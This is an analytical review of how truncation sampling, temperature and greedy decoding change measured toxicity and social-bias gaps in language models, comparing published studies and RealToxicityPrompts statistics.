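Nucleus sampling can discard fairly probable words. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, give the example of "My name", after which GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96. With $p=0.95$, the nucleus contains only "is", so the decoder drops "was" and "'s". After "The", the same rule keeps over ten thousand words, most with tiny probabilities.

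Hewitt and colleagues proposed two rules that set a minimum probability instead. Epsilon sampling keeps every token with a probability above a fixed floor $\epsilon$, for example 0.0003. Eta sampling lowers the floor where many words are possible:

$$\eta=\min\left(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-h}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, and $e^{h}$ can be read as the effective number of choices. With $\epsilon=0.0009$, the floor starts to fall once that number exceeds about 33.

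In a second analysis of the same five models, Garcés Arias and colleagues compared these rules with top-k and nucleus sampling, and their figures for the older rules were slightly different. A rule's retained mass is the average probability of the tokens it keeps.

| Rule | Average tokens kept | Retained mass | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 10 | 82% | 18.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 92% | 8.1% |
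| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 86 | 92% | 8.8% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 211 | 96% | 4.7% |
| Epsilon, 0.0003 | 91 | 96% | 4.2% |
| Eta, 0.0009 | 89 | 95% | 5.3% |

Epsilon sampling excluded less than half as many human tokens as nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$, although both kept about 90 tokens on average. For a fixed total number of tokens kept across a text, a rule retains the most probability by keeping the most probable tokens wherever they occur. Epsilon sampling does this because it applies the same probability floor at every position. Nucleus sampling uses much of that total on thousands of very improbable words after openings like "The", but drops a word with a probability of 2% or 3% after "My name".

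The floor removed only half as much probability, retaining 96% against 92%, although Garcés Arias and colleagues describe the retained mass of these rules as comparable. Nucleus sampling with $p=0.95$ also retained 96%, and it excluded 4.7% of human tokens, against 4.2% for the floor. At equal retained mass, then, the floor is only slightly better at keeping the words that people use, and most of its advantage comes from retaining more probability per token.

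### Exclusion and removed probability

In every row of the table, the exclusion rate is close to the probability that the rule removed. The same holds for locally typical sampling, which keeps tokens whose improbability is near the average for their position and can drop the most probable token. Its strictest setting removed 54% of the probability and excluded 55% of the human tokens.

A perfect model would show this pattern. If writers' choices followed the model's probabilities, a choice would fall outside the retained set with probability $1-Z_t$ at each position, where $Z_t$ is the retained mass there. The expected exclusion rate would be the average of $1-Z_t$, which is the removed mass. The match suggests that plain sampling, given the same human text to continue, would draw its next word from the tail about as often as people do, while a truncating decoder never does.

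Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that this match between averages does not establish that the models are calibrated, meaning that words they give a probability of 5% occur 5% of the time. Too much tail probability in one kind of context can offset too little in another. The tail can also have the right total probability but divide it wrongly among words. If the tail holds 5% of the probability and writers choose from it 5% of the time, the exclusion rate equals the removed mass. But if insults make up a tenth of the model's tail probability and a hundredth of the writers' tail choices, plain sampling produces those insults ten times as often as writers do.

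Direct comparisons with many human answers to the same prompt do find such errors. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used 3,085 sentence openings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", each with at least 100 human completions. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters assigned a probability of only about 25% to words that three quarters of the participants gave. Its probabilities matched the human rates reasonably well for words that nearly everyone or hardly anyone gave, but poorly for words in between. Other Pythia sizes showed similar patterns.

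Part of the gap may arise because guessing the next word in an experiment differs from writing, and earlier research cited by Jacobs and Grobol found that people's guesses lean toward frequent words. But the gap is too large to treat the match between exclusion and removed probability mass as evidence that individual words have the right probabilities.

### Truncation as a correction

Like Aboulalaâ, Hewitt and colleagues see truncation as a correction for the way models hedge in training, giving a little probability even to words that nobody would use. They write the result as a mixture:

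$$P_{\text{model}}=\lambda P_{\text{true}}+(1-\lambda)Q$$

Here $P_{\text{true}}$ is the distribution of the language, $Q$ is a nearly uniform smoothing distribution over the whole vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. On this account, a word drawn from $Q$ is noise. Hewitt and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. Its text was locally coherent without smoothing, but with uniform smoothing it turned into nonsense once the model drew a word that its counts did not support.

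Smoothing could make a model produce harmful text that people wouldn't write. Suppose $Q$ has a weight of 5%, and 100 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 are slurs. Smoothing alone then gives slurs a probability of 0.01% per token, so about 2% of 200-token texts contain one, even in contexts where people would never use them. Truncation would remove these slurs and bring the rate closer to the human rate.

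The experimental support comes partly from MAUVE, a score with a maximum of 1 that compares a collection of machine texts with a collection of human texts. On web text, GPT-2 Large scored 0.845 with plain sampling and 0.936 with nucleus sampling, and the smaller versions gained far more. MAUVE penalises both implausible text and missing variety, so the gain doesn't come simply from producing predictable sentences. In a study by Hewitt and colleagues, human readers preferred eta sampling to nucleus sampling by 53% to 40%, but the study did not include plain sampling.

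Results on other measures depend heavily on what the model is compared with. In *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) measured how far the next-token probabilities of GPT-2 and a similar model were from those of GPT-J, a larger model, and from the actual words of web texts. They used total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all tokens. Stronger truncation or a lower temperature moved the models further from GPT-J but generally closer to the web texts. The researchers had no clear explanation for the move towards the web texts.

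A likely reason is that each context in the web texts is followed by only one observed word. The distance to that word depends only on the probability the model gives it, so a model gets the best average score by putting all its probability on the most common continuation. The measure is therefore mode-seeking, and a better score is weak evidence that rare continuations have the right frequency. GPT-J is also not a neutral reference, since it may share GPT-2's errors in the tail.

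The exclusion figures also limit how much uniform smoothing is possible. Epsilon sampling at 0.0003 kept about 91 tokens on average, so nearly all of $Q$ would fall on the tokens it removed. Those tokens held at most 4.5% of the model's probability after allowing for rounding, and people chose them 4.2% of the time. Taken at face value, these averages allow a smoothing weight of up to about 0.3%, while Hewitt and colleagues mention 20% as a possible upper limit. The test texts may have been harder to predict than the training text, which would raise the exclusion rate and hide some smoothing. But even a weight of 0.3% per token would put at least one noise word into 45% of 200-token texts.

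### Which rare texts get too little probability

In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) measured the errors directly by treating the output of a trained model as a language, so that the true probabilities were known. They trained new models on a million sentences from it and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sentences.

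The new models gave the fresh sentences too little probability. Any imperfect model must show some average shortfall in log-probability, so the pattern of the shortfall is more informative than its existence. The shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. LeBrun and colleagues found the missing probability in ill-formed text, not in the most common sentences. They made the ill-formed text by applying up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions to each sentence. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement levelled off. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial language may be less structured than a natural one.

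Truncation would correct one of these errors by removing much of the ill-formed text, but it would aggravate the other by cutting rare, well-formed sentences that already have too little probability. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a probability floor can guarantee that every retained token is possible in the true language. If the model never understates a log-probability by more than $\delta$, a floor of $1-e^{-\delta}$ is high enough, though it also removes some valid tokens.

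The guarantee holds for a floor of 0.0003 only if the model never understates a token's probability by more than 0.03% of its value, which is demanding in practice. It also covers only whether a token is possible, so a decoder that keeps only possible tokens can still produce threats at the wrong rate.

### Errors that grow with length

The exclusion rate describes a model that always continues human text. In generation, a model continues its own text, and errors can build up.

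*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured the build-up in base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It compared the models' entropy at each step of their own samples with their log loss on human text, which is the average of $-\log P$ over the words people wrote. The two should match if a model's uncertainty is right. The log loss stayed level or fell slightly along the human texts, while the entropy of the samples kept rising over as many as 1,024 tokens. One of the three datasets was WritingPrompts, which also supplied the story prompts for the GPT-2 toxicity experiment.

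Larger models did little better on stories and encyclopedia articles but improved more on computer code. Cao and colleagues offer a simplified explanation in which a model derails after producing a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common item is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such a token after $m$ training examples falls roughly as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. For prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the chance hardly falls, because more data keeps bringing in new rare items. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so the chance falls faster. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take $10^{10}$ times as much data.

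Slightly lowering the temperature brought the entropy back into line, but it also raised the log loss, so the models gave human text less probability. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, makes the related theoretical point that even a very small uniform error can produce an entropy mismatch that grows without limit as texts get longer.

Recent chat models seem to need truncation less at temperature 1. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) found that truncation didn't improve accuracy at temperatures 0.7 and 1 in models that also held up at higher temperatures, although Llama-3.1-8B gained about 11 points at temperature 1 on one test. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that most decoders performed about equally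 at temperature 1 across 29 models. But Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy much as a lower temperature does, so we can't apply these results to base models.

Garcés Arias and colleagues ran a small test of whether looser truncation makes base models' text more human-like. They trained classifiers to tell human from machine text by how predictable it was and how varied its wording was. Replacing nucleus sampling with the 0.0003 floor made Qwen2-7B's text clearly harder to detect, but for GPT2-XL the result depended on the classifier. The researchers did not include plain sampling in the test or have people judge the quality of this text.

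### A harmful tilt that depends on the tail

Suppose that under plain sampling, a model produces harmful continuations more often than they occur in human writing, and that nucleus sampling at $p=0.9$ removes the excess. Plain sampling leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the excess comes from the model and it would be a mistake to call it an artefact of "bad sampling". Reporting only the truncated rate would hide this excess.

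An excess of harmful continuations that appears only when the decoder keeps the tail doesn't show that the model learned it from its training data. People may write such things at that rate, in which case truncation removes a true feature of the corpus. But hedging during training could also have put the harmful words in the tail, and GPT-2's flatter token distribution would be an error of that kind. Or the samples may have drifted into strange text in which a judge finds more harm. The same explanations are possible when such an excess is of kind or helpful continuations.

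An experimenter could adapt the exclusion method to separate these explanations. They would add up the model's probability for harmful words in the tail at each position in a human text, then compare the total with the number of such words the writers used. Equal totals would suggest that the model reproduces human usage, at least for single words, and a larger total for the model would indicate an error in its probabilities. Since the model would always be continuing human text, drift could not affect the result. The corpora of Garcés Arias and colleagues contain up to about 1.3 million tokens, of which some 100,000 would fall outside a nucleus of $p=0.9$. If one in 200 of those were harmful, the count would be about 500, with a random error of roughly 4%.

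Drift needs a separate check on generated text because it should make the harmful share rise from the beginning of the samples to the end. Stories can also grow more violent as their plots develop, so the check should compare the samples with human continuations of the same prompts at the same positions.

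## Comparisons between social groups that reverse with the sampling settings

In many bias studies, researchers give a model matched prompts, such as "The man worked as" and "The woman worked as", and compare the rates of negative continuations for the two groups. Changing the sampling settings can shift these rates by different amounts and reverse the comparison.

The sixteen-word example shows how a sampling setting can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose the single likely word is negative after the prompt about group A and harmless after the prompt about group B, while the fifteen less likely words are harmless for A and negative for B. The model's unmodified probabilities give negative rates of 25% for A and 75% for B, but temperature 0.5 changes these to 62.5% and 37.5%, so A now appears to fare worse than B. Nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$ keeps B's rate higher.

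### Sweeps on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

Dhamala and colleagues looked for such changes in two base models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-Neo 1.3B, using two sets of prompts. The first set consisted of short templates that each named one of eleven groups defined by gender, race, religion or sexual orientation, such as "The gay person was known for". The second set, taken from the BOLD benchmark, consisted of the openings of Wikipedia sentences about men and women.

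The researchers generated 100 texts for every prompt and setting and cut each to a single sentence. They varied $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, $k$ from 10 to 2,000 and temperature from 0.4 to 0.9. They rated sentiment from −1 to 1 with VADER, a rule-based tool that uses a word list, and counted scores of −0.25 or lower as negative. They also used a classifier trained on human labels to rate regard, meaning how respected the text makes the group it mentions seem.

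The share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard varied widely with $k$, from 16.5% to 36.8% for the group "Asian", from 17.4% to 36.3% for "Christian" and from 17.6% to 31.8% for "straight".

Some comparisons also changed direction. GPT-2's continuations were more positive in sentiment for Christians than for Muslims at low values of $p$, but this order reversed above about 0.65. In GPT-Neo, the order of the white and black groups reversed near $k=250$. An experimenter who tried only one setting could have reported either order, depending on the setting.

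The sweeps didn't include plain sampling, so they don't directly show which order the model's own probabilities would produce. The settings closest to plain sampling, $p=0.9$ for the religious groups and $k=2{,}000$ for the racial ones, are the better guide. But nucleus sampling at 0.9 still discards up to a tenth of the probability at every step.

### Smaller gaps in more varied text

Dhamala and colleagues measured diversity by the entropy of three-word sequences in the generated texts. More diverse output was more negative, with correlations above 0.83 on the templates and above 0.90 on BOLD for every decoder and both measures. Human ratings of quality were not consistently related to negativity.

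The gaps between related groups shrank as temperature or $p$ increased, because negative regard rose faster for the group that started with less of it. When GPT-2's temperature was raised, the share of continuations with negative regard rose from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men, so the gap fell from 11.0 points to 4.8. When $p$ was raised in GPT-Neo, the share rose from 14.2% to 34.9% for Christians and from 37.6% to 45.5% for atheists, so the gap fell from 23.4 points to 10.6.

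A count of negative words showed the same pattern. As $p$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their share of the text grew from 0.34% to 1.67% for Christians but only from 2.26% to 2.63% for atheists. This fits the head-or-tail explanation of GPT-2's toxicity if negative words are mostly in the tail after prompts about a favoured group and more often in the head after prompts about a disfavoured one.

A low temperature can widen the gap between two groups even when there are only two possible next words. Suppose one word is negative and the other neutral, and at temperature 1 the model gives the negative word a probability of 30% for one group and 40% for the other. Temperature 0.5 squares the odds, so 3:7 becomes 9:49 and 2:3 becomes 4:9. The probabilities fall to 15.5% and 30.8%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 15. Squaring keeps the order of the two groups, so a reversal requires a more complex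 case, such as classes with several words each or an average over several prompts.

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, had compared decoders on GPT-1, GPT-2 Small and XLNet, a base model of similar size. They generated 1,000 texts per group with top-k sampling ($k=40$ at temperature 0.7) and another 1,000 with nucleus sampling ($p=0.95$). These are the shares with negative regard:

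| Model | Groups | Top-k | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Black / White | 33% / 22% | 35% / 30% |
| GPT-1 | man / woman | 24% / 21% | 33% / 29% |
| GPT-1 | gay / straight | 31% / 22% | 38% / 29% |
| GPT-2 | Black / White | 35% / 24% | 46% / 36% |
| GPT-2 | man / woman | 31% / 21% | 36% / 30% |
| GPT-2 | gay / straight | 53% / 18% | 53% / 31% |
| XLNet | Black / White | 23% / 14% | 35% / 29% |
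| XLNet | man / woman | 24% / 12% | 28% / 24% |
| XLNet | gay / straight | 50% / 21% | 43% / 26% |

None of the nine comparisons reverses. Seven of the gaps are smaller under nucleus sampling, one is unchanged and one is a point larger. In GPT-2, the gap between gay and straight people narrows from 35 points to 22 entirely because the negative share for straight people rises. Dhamala and colleagues' finding about shrinking gaps therefore holds in most of these cases too. However, the two settings differ in both temperature and truncation, so we cannot tell from the table how much each contributes.

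Looser sampling can increase both the negative and positive shares of continuations by reducing the neutral share. Sheng and colleagues also had the models continue 2,019 prompts in African American English and 2,019 equivalents in a dialect closer to standard English. On the African American English prompts, GPT-2's continuations were 15% negative and 22% positive in sentiment with greedy decoding, and 20% negative and 31% positive with nucleus sampling. For regard, however, GPT-2's continuations for "Black" had a higher negative share and a lower positive share (12% against 16%) under nucleus sampling than under top-k.

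On three other measures, Sheng and colleagues found beam search the least biased decoder, followed by greedy decoding. One of these measures compares the sentiment of texts whose prompts differ only in the group, country or occupation named. The researchers generated one text per prompt, so two randomly sampled texts could differ in sentiment by chance, and the measure would count that difference as bias. Beam search avoids much of this by producing similar sentences across prompts. Its GPT-2 texts used 845 different words, compared with 3,443 for nucleus sampling. Sheng and colleagues note that none of the bias measures accounts for diversity.

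### Toxicity after female and male prompts

In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) divided the mean toxicity of GPT-2's texts for female BOLD prompts by the mean for male ones. A ratio above 1 means the texts for female prompts were more toxic on average. They generated 20 continuations per prompt at each nonzero temperature and a single continuation per prompt with greedy decoding.

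With ten-token continuations, the female texts were more toxic than the male texts at temperature 1 but less toxic at temperature 0.6. Greedy decoding gave disproportionately high toxicity ratios between the two groups. With beam search, the ratio ranged from 0.82 to 1.65, depending on the number of beams and the length of the text.

The length of the generated text affected the ratio even with the same decoder. In another part of the study, the ratio on BOLD rose from 1.07 at ten tokens to 1.43 at fifty. On a second set of prompts, made from templates such as "The woman is the most", it started at 1.27 and ended at 1.23, with no steady trend in between. A result for ten-token texts may not apply to whole paragraphs.

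The scorer can reverse a comparison too. For GPT-3 on BOLD, at temperature 1 and ten tokens, the ratio was 1.83 with the toxicity classifier Detoxify and 0.85 with the Perspective API. Changing the temperature to 0.6 or the length to thirty tokens left Detoxify's ratio above 1.6 or equal to it, and Perspective's between 0.83 and 0.84. In this case the choice of scorer determined the direction and the decoder did not. (The one GPT-3 version that the paper names, text-curie-001, had been tuned to follow instructions, so this may not be a result about a base model.)

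A text can also be toxic without insulting the group in the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a text in which a bride is raped. Detoxify scored the text 0.98, and a comparison by gender would count it as toxicity toward women.

### A study with the opposite trend

Das and Balke (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, found that toxicity and negative sentiment fell as the temperature rose. They tested GPT-2 Large, two sizes of GPT-Neo and three sizes of GPT-3 on prompts about black and white people. For each group, they used ten prompts about respect, such as "was regarded as", and ten about occupation, and sampled 150 continuations of 50 tokens per prompt at each setting. Changing $k$ had no clear effect. Overall, scores were much higher for black people than for white people, and they report no reversal.

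Some of the printed p-values cannot be right. In one row, a rank correlation of −0.01 across eight temperatures has a p-value of 0.03, while elsewhere a correlation of 0.97 across eight values of $p$ has a p-value of 0.30 and so counts as no relation. But errors in the p-values could not explain why 159 of the 168 correlations with temperature in the tables are negative. These correlations are not independent, though, because the same prompts and models recur.

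This contradicts the link between diversity and negativity that Dhamala and colleagues found, although both studies used GPT-Neo 1.3B and prompts from the same family of templates. Length may be one reason. Dhamala and colleagues kept one sentence, whereas a 50-token text generated at low temperature has room to repeat a negative phrase.

The sentiment thresholds also differ. Das and Balke required a score of at least 0.5 on VADER's negative scale, which reflects how much of a text is negative. Repetition would help a text reach that threshold. Scoring the same continuations after one sentence and after 50 tokens would test this explanation.

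The toxicity classifier adds uncertainty. When Das and Balke tested it on labelled comments, 42% of the comments it classified as toxic were not (a precision of 0.58). If such errors are more common in repetitive text, or in text about black people, they could create a trend or a gap that human readers would not see.

Das and Balke also found that GPT-2 produced more toxic text with wide beams than with any top-k or nucleus setting, and they present this as contradicting Sheng and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Sheng and colleagues measured differences between groups, and a decoder can produce highly toxic text for every group with little difference between them.

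### Which reversals exceed sampling noise

The template set that Dhamala and colleagues extended has ten prompts per group. With 100 texts per prompt, each percentage would be based on 1,000 texts, and the difference between two percentages would have a standard error of about 2 points. The 20-point range for "Asian" is ten times that, so chance cannot explain it, even though it compares the two most extreme of ten settings. The gap between women and men narrows from 11.0 points to 4.8, a change a little over twice its standard error of 2.7 points. The gap between Christians and atheists narrows by more than four times the standard error of that change.

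The evidence for the reversals is weaker. A reversal is convincing only if the gap between the groups is clearly larger than chance would produce on both sides of the point where their curves cross. With these sample sizes, that requires a gap of about 4 points on each side. Dhamala and colleagues report no significance test for either crossing.

Generating more texts would not make up for the small number of templates. At $p=0.1$, most of the 100 continuations of a prompt are probably alike, so a group's negative share is close to the fraction of the ten templates that lead to a negative sentence. Replacing one template could then move the share by up to ten percentage points. A crossing near $p=0.65$ could be real for these prompts but disappear with others.

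The Christian–Muslim reversal also depends on VADER, the less reliable of the two scorers. When Dhamala and colleagues had people label 164 low-quality texts, the labels had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the regard classifier and 0.51 with VADER. Shuffling the words in good sentences slightly lowered the share that each scorer classified as negative. Scrambled word order alone therefore would not make diverse text look more negative, though text sampled at loose settings can have other flaws.

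Toxicity ratios are noisier because toxic texts are rare. Suppose each gender had 1,000 prompts with 20 texts per prompt, and 2% of the texts were toxic. Each gender would have about 400 toxic texts, and the ratio would have a standard error of at least 7%. The ratio of 1.07 that Akyürek and colleagues found at ten tokens would be at most one standard error above 1. If the ratio at temperature 0.6 was similarly close to 1, chance could explain the reversal between the two temperatures.

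One greedy text per prompt would give only about 20 toxic texts per gender and a standard error of about 32%. Repeating the greedy run would produce the same texts, so only more prompts would reduce the error. The high greedy ratios could therefore be due to the small sample or to the tendency of low temperatures to widen gaps.

One text per prompt can be enough if there are many prompts. Sheng and colleagues used 2,019 prompts per dialect. At that sample size, if about 15% of the texts for each dialect are negative, the difference between the two percentages has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. No decoder reversed the order of the dialects in any of their three models, though the difference disappeared in GPT-2 under top-k sampling.

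In these older base models, the choice of decoder can greatly change the size of a difference between groups, but the data do not establish that any particular reversal in direction was more than noise.

### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated these sweeps on a newer base model. The closest recent evidence comes from models with further training, and the clearest reversal is in a diffusion language model. This type of model starts with a row of blanks and fills them over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied LLaDA-8B-Instruct in *Who Gets Unmasked?*. The model's default sampler proposes a word for every blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probabilities, so an improbable word is less likely to be kept even after the sampler has drawn it.

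In stories about a manager, the model gave a female protagonist 66% of the probability, but the default sampler made the manager a woman in only 21% of stories. The study used at least 20 stories per prompt, which puts the standard error at about 9 points at most, so the reversal is far too large to be chance.

Unlike the GPT-2 studies, this one also estimated the model's own rate. Che and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities for the blank text and found that it closely matched the rate in a check of 120 samples for each of 60 prompts, drawn with a procedure that should leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

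Favouring probable words cannot by itself turn a 66% majority into a minority. Che and colleagues found a second cause: the sampler first fills the positions where the model is most certain, and the words it puts there make a male pronoun more likely. They took prompts on which the model was evenly balanced between male and female protagonists, had different samplers write the early words, and then finished all the stories in the same random order. The protagonist was male in 69% of stories when the early words were written in the confidence-based order, compared with 49% when they were written in a random order.

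Ordinary left-to-right models do not have this second problem, because they generate tokens in a fixed order. In the same study, 78.6% of the protagonists written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were female at temperature 1 and 81.7% were female with greedy decoding, a small shift toward the majority. *Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026) tested three diffusion models with 24 sampling configurations and found that the ranking of the models by bias often changed.

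Results from other tuned models vary. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that bias rose and fell with temperature in ways that differed between four models. Pandey and Chhetri (2026), in *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested seven chat models on stereotypes about Nepali society. Across decoder settings, the models' rate of stereotyped completions stayed between 74.0% and 75.5%, while a measure of their agreement with biased statements ranged from 0.36 to 0.43.

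*LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of simulated court judgments, found fewer significant differences between groups at a higher temperature and suggests that randomness may mask underlying bias. Noise can hide a difference, but if the higher temperature is no greater than 1, the smaller difference is also closer to the difference in the model's own probabilities, and low-temperature decoding may account for part of the larger difference.

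Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, come closer to covering newer base models, with six models from the Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Mixtral families. They tested whether a model uses a person's stated pronouns in two ways, by checking which pronoun makes a sentence most probable and by checking the first pronoun in generated text. The two methods gave conflicting results in 20.2% of cases. The study did not vary the decoder.

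Some conflict is unavoidable, because a test based on the most probable pronoun rounds each rate to 0% or 100%, as greedy decoding does. If the correct pronoun has a probability of 60% for one group and 95% for another, the test shows no difference, although the model's own probabilities imply error rates of 40% and 5%.

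## RealToxicityPrompts scores obtained with different decoders

RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark for toxic continuations, supplied the toxic prompts in the GPT-2 experiment. Researchers have run it with greedy decoding, low temperatures and nucleus sampling, and have reported the results as averages, maxima and percentages. Two scores on the benchmark can therefore differ even when the models behave alike.

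### The original protocol

Gehman and colleagues collected about 100,000 sentence openings, averaging 12 tokens, to use as prompts. They classed a prompt as toxic if its Perspective score was at least 0.5, which gave 21,744 toxic and 77,272 non-toxic prompts. For each prompt, they drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens from each model. They used temperature 1 and nucleus sampling at $p=0.9$, so these were not quite samples from the model's full distribution.

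RealToxicityPrompts reports two statistics. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2 Small had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on the toxic ones. GPT-3, a far larger model, scored within 0.02 of GPT-2 Small on all four measures.

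The figure of 0.48 is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, so the chance for a single continuation is much lower. If each continuation is toxic with probability $q$, the chance of at least one in 25 is $1-(1-q)^{25}$, which reaches 0.48 when $q$ is 2.6%. If $q$ varies between prompts, its average must be higher than that, because a second toxic continuation of the same prompt adds nothing to the count. Surana and colleagues used the same model, temperature and $p$ but drew one continuation per prompt, and their 4.2% is consistent with this. The two studies used different versions of the scorer, and the newer one covered only some of the prompts, but 0.48 and 4.2% could still describe almost the same behaviour.

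### Why a maximum depends on the tail

Let $F(s)$ be the share of a prompt's possible continuations that score $s$ or less. The highest of 25 independent scores is at most $s$ with probability $F(s)^{25}$. That probability is one half when $F(s)=0.5^{1/25}$, or about 0.973, so the typical maximum is around the 97th percentile of the scores.

Suppose that 98% of a prompt's continuations score 0.05 and 2% score 0.95. The mean is 0.068 and the expected maximum is 0.41. If truncation removes half of the toxic continuations, the mean falls only to 0.059, while the expected maximum falls to 0.25. The greedy continuation most likely scores 0.05 in both cases.

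On toxic prompts, toxicity probability has the opposite weakness. It barely changes with the continuation rate, because at least one of the 25 draws is nearly always toxic. Halving the continuation rate from 30% to 15% lowers the toxicity probability only from nearly 100% to 98%.

Toxicity probability also depends on how toxic texts are spread over the prompts. A model with a continuation rate of 5% has a toxicity probability of 72% if every prompt has a 5% chance of yielding toxic text, but only 5% if 5% of prompts always yield it and the rest never do. A low temperature makes the draws for a prompt more alike, so it can lower toxicity probability without changing the continuation rate.

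*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in 17 languages, shows such a conflict between two measures of toxicity. It compared six multilingual models, all trained further after pretraining, using ten continuations per prompt. In the languages with the most training text, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average toxicity (0.197) but the lowest share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation (26%). BLOOMZ, a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged 0.182, with a share of 34%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's toxic continuations were probably concentrated on fewer prompts.

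The number of continuations sampled per prompt also affects the scores, and it differs within the original study. Gehman and colleagues sampled only ten per prompt for PPLM, a slow method that steers GPT-2's internal states away from toxic text, compared with 25 for ordinary GPT-2. They also list top-k sampling with $k=10$ for PPLM. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM had a toxicity probability of 0.17, against 0.48 for ordinary GPT-2. But with ten continuations, ordinary GPT-2 could have scored as low as 0.23, so the smaller sample could account for most of the apparent improvement.

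### Decoders and statistics in later studies

*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's report on its first Llama models, used greedy decoding on all 100,000 prompts and averaged the scores. The average was 0.106 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.128 for the 65-billion-parameter model. The report calls these figures "comparable" with 0.087 for DeepMind's Chinchilla, but notes that the sampling strategy, number of prompts and date of scoring differed. If greedy decoding affects these models the way low temperature affected GPT-2, it understates toxicity on the non-toxic prompts, which make up 78% of the set, and overstates it on the rest. The direction of the overall error is unknown.

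For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta switched to ToxiGen, a benchmark for hate speech about minority groups. Meta sampled at temperature 0.1 with $p=0.9$ and reported the percentage of toxic texts. Tested this way, the first 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 23.00% and its successor 21.25%. These percentages can be compared with each other, but not with the earlier score of 0.106.

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) set the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding). They used 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 severely toxic ones and 400 from a different benchmark. For the base model Llama 3.1 8B, a hate-speech classifier scored 2.1% of the texts above 0.5 on the random prompts and 14.0% on the severely toxic ones.

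*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) also used greedy decoding, but it used the 1,199 "challenging" prompts and scored the continuations with the open classifier Detoxify. Jain and colleagues used half-documents of about 400 tokens as prompts, which are far longer than the original sentence openings.

| Study | Prompts | Decoder and texts per prompt | Statistic | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | All of RealToxicityPrompts | Temperature 1, p = 0.9; 25 texts | Expected maximum; at least one toxic | Perspective |
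| *LLaMA* | All of RealToxicityPrompts | Greedy; 1 text | Average score | Perspective |
| *Llama 2* | ToxiGen | Temperature 0.1, p = 0.9 | Share toxic | ToxiGen's metric |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Random and severe subsets, plus 400 others | Temperature 0; 1 text | Share toxic | Hate-speech classifier |
| *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* | Challenging subset | Greedy; 1 text | Toxicity score | Detoxify |
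| Jain and colleagues | Their own | Temperature 0.7, p = 1; 10 texts | Average score | Perspective |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | Challenging subset | Temperature 0.1; 3 texts | Average, maximum, at least one toxic | Perspective |
| Surana and colleagues | Part of RealToxicityPrompts | Temperature 1, p = 0.9; 1 text | Share toxic | Perspective |

Models within one row can usually be compared, since they share a decoder and a scorer. The first and last rows have the most similar decoders, but their statistics need the conversion above. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* shares its prompts, nearly greedy decoding and two base models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B) with Saglam and Kalogerias. The classifiers differ, so the scores can't be compared, but readers could check whether both studies rank the two models the same way.

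Studies that use the same decoder can still report very different toxicity results. *LLaMA* reports an average score of 0.106 for its 7-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding. Hawkins and colleagues, also with greedy decoding, found that 2.2% of texts from Llama 2 7B were toxic on random prompts from the same set. The studies used different models, statistics and scorers. An average includes the low scores of many harmless texts, and the hate-speech classifier that Hawkins and colleagues used looks for abuse aimed at groups, so it should not flag ordinary swearing.

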